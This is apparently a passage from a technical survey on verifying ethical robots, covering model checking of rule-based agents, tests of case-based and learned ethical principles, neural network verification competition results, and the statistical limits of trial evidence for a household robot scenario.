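A proof about one set of rules may not apply after the rules change. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) checks agents whose ethical scores and goals depend on the situation. In every cycle, the paper's system, Juno, returns to its default settings and applies the changes for each condition that holds, such as "it is night and people are awake". It then uses the HERA reasoner to determine which actions are permissible.

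They tried two ethical theories in a simulated smart home. When the children were noisy while a parent wanted to watch television, the utilitarian home switched on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian home refused, because that would have used the children only as a means. It did switch on the console when the parent was wrapping Christmas presents, since the children would benefit from the presents.

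The model checker explored every combination of conditions and every order in which they could change. For both homes, it proved:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

D means that the agent has attempted an action, so whenever the home believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. That is useful to know, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so an evacuation an hour later would satisfy the formula. An attempt that failed because people couldn't see in the dark would also satisfy it. A similar formula for the hallway would need a time limit, because a warning is useless after the person has fallen.

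Checks like this would help a family that adjusts its robot's rules. Suppose the family adds a context for parties in which the robot mustn't interrupt guests. The model checker could return a counterexample in which a guest approaches the open hatch and the robot stays silent, and the family could then add an exception. Dennis and colleagues see this use for counterexamples. But their system requires that the conditions not produce conflicting scores, and they left real conflicts to later work. They also ask whose values engineers collect and whom they leave out.

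The prototype that Ghosh and Smith published in 2025 also deals with changing contexts. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), the prototype covers settings with several agents, and its case study is an unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

### Between the beliefs and the hallway

Bremner and colleagues describe their system as what they believe to be the first formally verified ethical robot, with a footnote that limits the claim to a simple laboratory scenario. "Formally verified decision module" would be more accurate, because the proof covers only one part of the robot:

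| Part of the robot | Does the proof cover it? | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the module applies the laws | Yes | None, if the translation to Java is accurate |
| Code that compares distances with a threshold | No | The code prefers the task that leaves the person nearer the hatch |
| Size of the threshold | No | The robot treats half a metre from the hatch as safe |
| Simulator | No | The person walks faster than predicted |
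| Planner | No | It never proposes shutting the hatch |
| Perception | No | The robot mistakes the open hatch for a rug |
| The laws themselves | No | The robot blocks an owner who is fetching wine |

Surprisingly, the proofs do not cover the code that works out comparisons from the distances. AJPF never runs that code, because the artificial environment supplies the results. The inequalities in the paper's printed formula are reversed. If the robot's code had contained the same error, every proof would still have succeeded while the robot favoured tasks that brought people closer to danger. The trials with two Nao robots would have exposed the error immediately, because the robot would not have intercepted anyone.

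Bremner and colleagues accept most of these limits and claim to prove only that the robot acts for the right reasons, meaning that the module never selects a task when it has rated another as better under its code of ethics. They use model checking to verify the decisions, while engineers validate the movement control with established techniques. Much of that control also exists in machines that make no decisions of their own.

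This defence is reasonable but limited. We judge people partly by what they knew, and we don't usually blame someone for walking past an open hatch they couldn't have seen. The proof also gives investigators good reason to check a verified robot's perception, predictions and thresholds first if it lets someone fall.

But "right reasons" overstates the result, because the method proves only that the module follows its priorities. An engineer could put obedience above human safety, rewrite the formulas to match, and get an equally valid proof. Correct reasoning also does little to help the person in the cellar if the robot's belief is false.

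Later work has closed some of the gap between the verified rules and the rest of the robot. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a supervisor for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The supervisor is a BDI agent with a single safety rule, which requires the robot to stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers wrote this requirement in structured English, a tool translated it into temporal logic, and AJPF checked the agent against it. They wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language designed for such checks, so they didn't need a translation from Python. They also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify how the agent connects to the controller, and they tested the whole robot in simulation and in the laboratory.

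This proof covers more of the software than the 2019 proof did, but its rule is much simpler and would not help the person at the hatch. Benjumea and colleagues exclude sensor processing, the software that carries messages between components, and the safety of the system as a whole. The proof covers the command to stop, not the robot's stopping distance. At one metre per second, a robot covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second.

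The beliefs are another weak point, because a BDI agent usually treats them as either true or false. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) instead models ethical decisions about risk with fuzzy Petri nets, formal diagrams in which a condition can be true to a degree. A robot could then treat "the person is close to danger" as partly true, but someone would still have to decide how true it must be before the robot leaves its errand.

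Probabilistic model checking addresses mistaken beliefs more directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a framework that accounts for the errors of a trained perception system when verifying the whole machine. Researchers have applied the framework to mobile robot controllers and to a system that monitors drivers' attention in cars with shared control.

Suppose the robot in the hallway detects 98% of the hazards that a person has not noticed, the verified module always chooses to intercept after a detection, and 90% of interceptions succeed. The person is then safe in about 88% of cases. A probabilistic model checker can extend this calculation to long sequences of events, including repeated attempts to detect the hatch. The result depends on the error rates that engineers supply, and a detection rate measured in a bright laboratory may be far too high for a dark hall.

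## What can be checked when the ethics comes from cases or training

A proof compares a program with a precise statement of what it should do, and designers often turn to cases or training because nobody could write that statement. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the general form of what a verifier tries to prove about a neural network:

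∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

Here *f* is the network, X is the set of inputs it might receive, and ψ is a condition its output must meet. For the household robot, ψ is that the output must not be "carry on to the fridge", which is easy to write. X is harder because it should contain every camera image of someone walking towards an open hatch they haven't noticed, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixels. If somebody could, the robot could use the definition directly and wouldn't need a trained network to recognise the danger.

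Sometimes ψ is missing too. Dennis and Fisher point out that many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a verifier has nothing to compare the program's answer with. According to Nallur, researchers often use dilemmas as tests anyway, and count a machine as a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. Passing such a test shows only that the machine gives its builders' preferred answer in one situation.

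Decided cases can serve as a partial specification. A requirement that the program agree with 200 given verdicts is precise, but it covers only those cases. Scenario properties, such as a ban on pushing anyone into a hatch, can add a little more. Dennis and Fisher think such properties are worth having even for learned systems that nobody can currently verify formally, because testers can use them too.

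### Testing a program that reasons from cases

The usual test is to hide some expert decisions and see whether the program reproduces them. For example, with 200 decided cases, a tester removes one, gives the program the case description without the verdict, and compares the program's answer with the experts' verdict. The tester then puts the case back and repeats the process with the next one.

If the experts said "carry on" in 150 of the 200 cases, a program that always says "carry on" scores 75% without examining any of them. If a second panel of experts would agree with the first on only 90% of the cases, a program that scores 90% does about as well as another expert. The score can be too high when later decisions rely on earlier ones, because the program may already have a near copy of a hidden case. Hiding every decision after a certain date is fairer, since a robot also has only past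 cases to go on. The published tests of Truth-Teller and SIROCCO measured the quality of comparisons and the relevance of retrieved material, so they don't provide a rate of correct verdicts.

Testers can also change the description of a case. The verdict should stay the same if the robot is fetching a newspaper instead of a drink, but it should probably change if the person has just opened the hatch themselves. Experts are also sensitive to wording. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in the presentation of a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, greatly affect people's views of it. So if a rewording changes the program's verdict, testers should show both versions to the experts before calling the change an error. For a robot, they should also try descriptions with likely sensor mistakes, such as a person's heading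 that is off by 20 degrees.

Some gaps in the case base can be counted. Suppose the program describes each hallway case with six yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is a child and whether the robot can reach them in time. That makes 64 combinations, and 40 stored cases cover at most 40 of them. The program can list the combinations that have no stored case, and experts can then decide what the robot should do in those that might occur. Testers can also remove every case involving a child, give the program a new one, and check whether it reports that it has no close precedent or applies one about adults. Neither method finds a feature that nobody thought to include. If no feature records whether the person is blind, the program would miss that important fact even if all 64 combinations had stored cases.

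### Checking a learned principle

GenEth, which learns inequalities from ethicists' verdicts, is easier to check because its result is explicit. Charisi and colleagues say that formal verification of learned ethics requires a symbolic representation of what the system has learned, and GenEth produces one. According to Dennis and Fisher, the principle for its simulated care robot divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions. A patient person can read them all, but Dennis and Fisher warn that even a set of rules this size may be programmed incorrectly or express people's values poorly.

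A computer can confirm that the inequalities accept every training case and reject its opposite. It can also check the whole rule when the scores are whole numbers in a small range. Under the first rule learned from the four hallway cases, one action is preferable to another if it is at least two points better at preventing harm, or at most one point worse on both harm and autonomy. With scores from −2 to 2, each difference lies between −4 and 4, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 combinations to check.

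The rule always prefers at least one of the two actions, which is good, but in nine combinations it prefers each to the other and so declares a tie:

| Differences (harm prevention, autonomy) | Combinations | Is a tie reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | Yes, the scores are identical |
| (1, −1) and its opposite | 2 | Perhaps, since each action is better on one duty |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and their opposites | 6 | No, one action is better on at least one duty and worse on neither |

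The six faults are easy to miss when reading the rule, and finding them required no ethical theory beyond the idea that a better score should make some difference.

However, the four cases and their opposites settle only 8 of the 81 combinations. The other 73 results depend on how GenEth generalises. No calculation can prove that ethicists would agree with those results, so the only way to find out is to ask them.

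Engineers need to repeat the checks whenever a new case changes the rule, but this takes little work for a rule this small. Dennis and Fisher imagine a robot that repeats the checks itself. It would learn its users' values as explicit rules, test each new version against standard scenarios, and flag any preference that conflicts with standard ethics. Someone would still have to choose the scenarios. If a family taught the robot to interrupt less often, the check might show that the robot now lets a child reach the open hatch.

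### The optimal policy and the trained one

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical. But a robot runs whatever policy its training produced, which may not be optimal. The guarantee applies to that policy only if it earns more total reward than the best unethical policy. In their rubbish game, the best unethical policy could earn almost as much as the optimal one.

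Engineers can calculate the optimal policy for a world as small as that game and compare it with the trained policy in every state. They can't do this for a house, where a policy that is close to optimal on average may still be dangerous. Suppose the robot earns 10 points per errand. On one errand in 1,000 it meets someone heading for the hatch, and it loses 100 points if it drives past them. A robot that ignores every such person loses an average of 0.1 points per errand, so it still earns 99% of the possible reward and its training results look excellent.

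Any proof also goes out of date if the robot keeps learning after installation. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) concludes that such systems will need some form of verification while they are running.

### What network verifiers can prove

Engineers can also examine the trained network directly. The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that a network still labels an image correctly after any change to it within a small limit.

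Many verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose an input *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, and two neurons pass it on to a third that subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range calculates bounds of −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately shrinks the bounds to −0.5 and 0.5. The best tools also track how neurons depend on each other, and split the problem only when the bounds are still too loose. The number of pieces can grow very quickly.

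Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of thirteen such tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, compared with 16 the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. These are some of its results:

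| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Label stays correct when the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
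| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays correct when every pixel may change by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays correct when between one and all of the pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Label stays correct when the pixels change | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a tool can prove a property depends on the type of network and the size of the change the network has to withstand, not only on the number of parameters. The winning tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the problems unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

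The first two rows are the most encouraging for robots because their properties cover whole ranges of situations. The safety certificates also include the controller and a model of how the machine moves. But each has only two to six inputs, and a household robot would first have to turn camera images into such inputs.

The indoor recognition networks are closer to what that robot needs, but their results show that local robustness can mean little in practice. The camera movements include shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at half a metre per second covers in 20 microseconds, and turns of 0.00025 degrees. The proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of particular images, so it doesn't apply to a hallway that is new to the network.

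Training a network to be robust makes proofs easier, but they still fail for many images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, one network in the competition report classified 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the network would still give the correct label after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

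Networks that handle language are harder still to verify. In one set of problems, a language model converted sentences, some of them medical queries to a chatbot, into lists of 30 numbers. The tools checked the small network that sorted these lists into two classes. It had about 4,000 parameters and had been trained to resist deliberate attacks, yet the tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Nobody verified the language model itself, which is the part that would have to interpret a robot's written rules.

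The verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Vibecheck, built with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no recorded errors. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the people who set the problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

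*Vancomycert* (2026) acknowledges that a bug in a verifier could undermine the whole safety case for its certified drug-delivery system. The paper also does not evaluate the trained network, since it aimed only to show that training could make the network meet a specification.

A proof about a network may also not hold for the code that runs it, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the code itself. The tools solved fewer than 10% of the problems containing whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what they could handle.

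### What 300 successful trials show

Most learned systems are too large for a useful proof, so their engineers have to rely on trials. Suppose the robot intercepts the person in all of 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A robot that fails once in every 100 encounters would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. For large numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

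| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

If 1,000 robots each met 50 people in danger a year, a 1% limit on failures would allow 500 failures a year. Errors in ethical judgements would add up in the same way. Most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on each of the 11 or so new questions in its test. Even if those questions were a random sample, which they weren't, the majority might still disagree with GenEth on up to 24% of similar questions.

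The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the engineers run 30 trials in each of ten hallways, and the robot's success depends entirely on the hallway's lighting and layout. The 300 trials are then closer to ten independent trials, and the limit rises to about 26%.

Above all, the limit applies only to situations like those tested. If all 300 trials involved adults in a well-lit hall, the robot could still fail every time with a child in the dark. Simulation makes it easy to run 30,000 trials, but the result then applies only to the simulated house and people.

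### A verified filter with a learned recogniser

In a hybrid layer, engineers can verify the rules but have to test the learned parts, which supply the facts. Suppose, for illustration, that the recogniser misses 2% of people in danger and that every interception works:

| Recogniser finds | Rules respond correctly | People protected |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.9%, according to tests | 97.9% |
| 98% | 100%, according to a proof | 98.0% |
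| 99% | 99.9%, according to tests | 98.9% |

Making the rules perfect raises the share of people protected by a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the recogniser's errors raises it by a full point. However good the rules are, the layer can't deliberately protect anyone the recogniser misses. If the only evidence for the recogniser is 300 trials without a miss, nobody can claim with 95% confidence that the whole system protects more than about 99% of people.

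The average can also hide a higher risk to one group. If the recogniser misses 1% of people who are walking and 21% of wheelchair users, and one person in twenty uses a wheelchair, the overall miss rate is still 2%. Testers would need enough trials with wheelchair users to measure the miss rate for that group separately.

Making the recogniser more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose the robot passes someone 1,000 times a month, and on only two of those occasions the person is heading for the hatch unawares. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the robot needlessly blocks someone about ten times a month, compared with the two times it needs to step in. The false alarms may lead the family to switch the layer off.

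It would be easy to prove that the 2026 governor by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut always stops the robot arm when the text classifier reports danger. The arm would still carry out about a third of the unacceptable tasks, because the classifier misses them.

Network verification can help with the recogniser, but only a little so far. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of an object detector. The detector took images only 52 pixels square, and its designers had replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. Such a proof also starts from an object the detector has already found, so it doesn't show how often the detector misses an object.

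### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Source of the specification | Method of checking | Assumptions | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layer with written rules | Designers' rules, restated as formulas | Model checking of the rules; trials of the robot | The checked model matches the code, and its inputs are realistic | Perception, predictions, thresholds and whether the rules are right |
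| Rules built into the agent | An ethical policy or theory | Model checking or formal proof | Someone has described the plans and their effects correctly | Ordinary plans that the agent takes to be ethical |
| Case-based reasoning | Past expert decisions | Hidden decisions, altered descriptions, a search for gaps | New situations resemble stored ones | Features that no case records |
| Learned principle | Labelled cases and scored features | Consistency with the cases; exhaustive checks of the inequalities; questions to experts | The robot scores the features correctly | Agreement on cases that nobody has judged |
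| Policy learned from rewards | A reward function | Proofs about the optimal policy, network verification, trials | Training came close enough to the optimum, and the simulator resembles the house | Rare situations, and harms that the reward leaves out |
| Model trained on moral judgements | A collection of people's verdicts | Hidden verdicts and reworded questions | The verdicts come from suitable people and cover similar situations | Unfamiliar questions, and whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones |
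| Hybrid with a verified filter | Written rules, plus labelled data for the learned parts | Proof for the rules, trials for the learned parts | The learned parts supply the right facts | Dangers that the learned parts miss |

The second column of the table gives the standard that the system has to meet, and no check can make the robot's ethics better than that standard. The fourth column lists the assumptions that must hold for a successful check to be evidence about the robot at home. The rows are not ranked, because a proof that depends on an untested assumption may be weaker evidence than a few hundred varied trials. Someone choosing a household robot could ask the manufacturer for evidence on each assumption in the robot's row, such as how often it fails to notice an open hatch in a dark hall.
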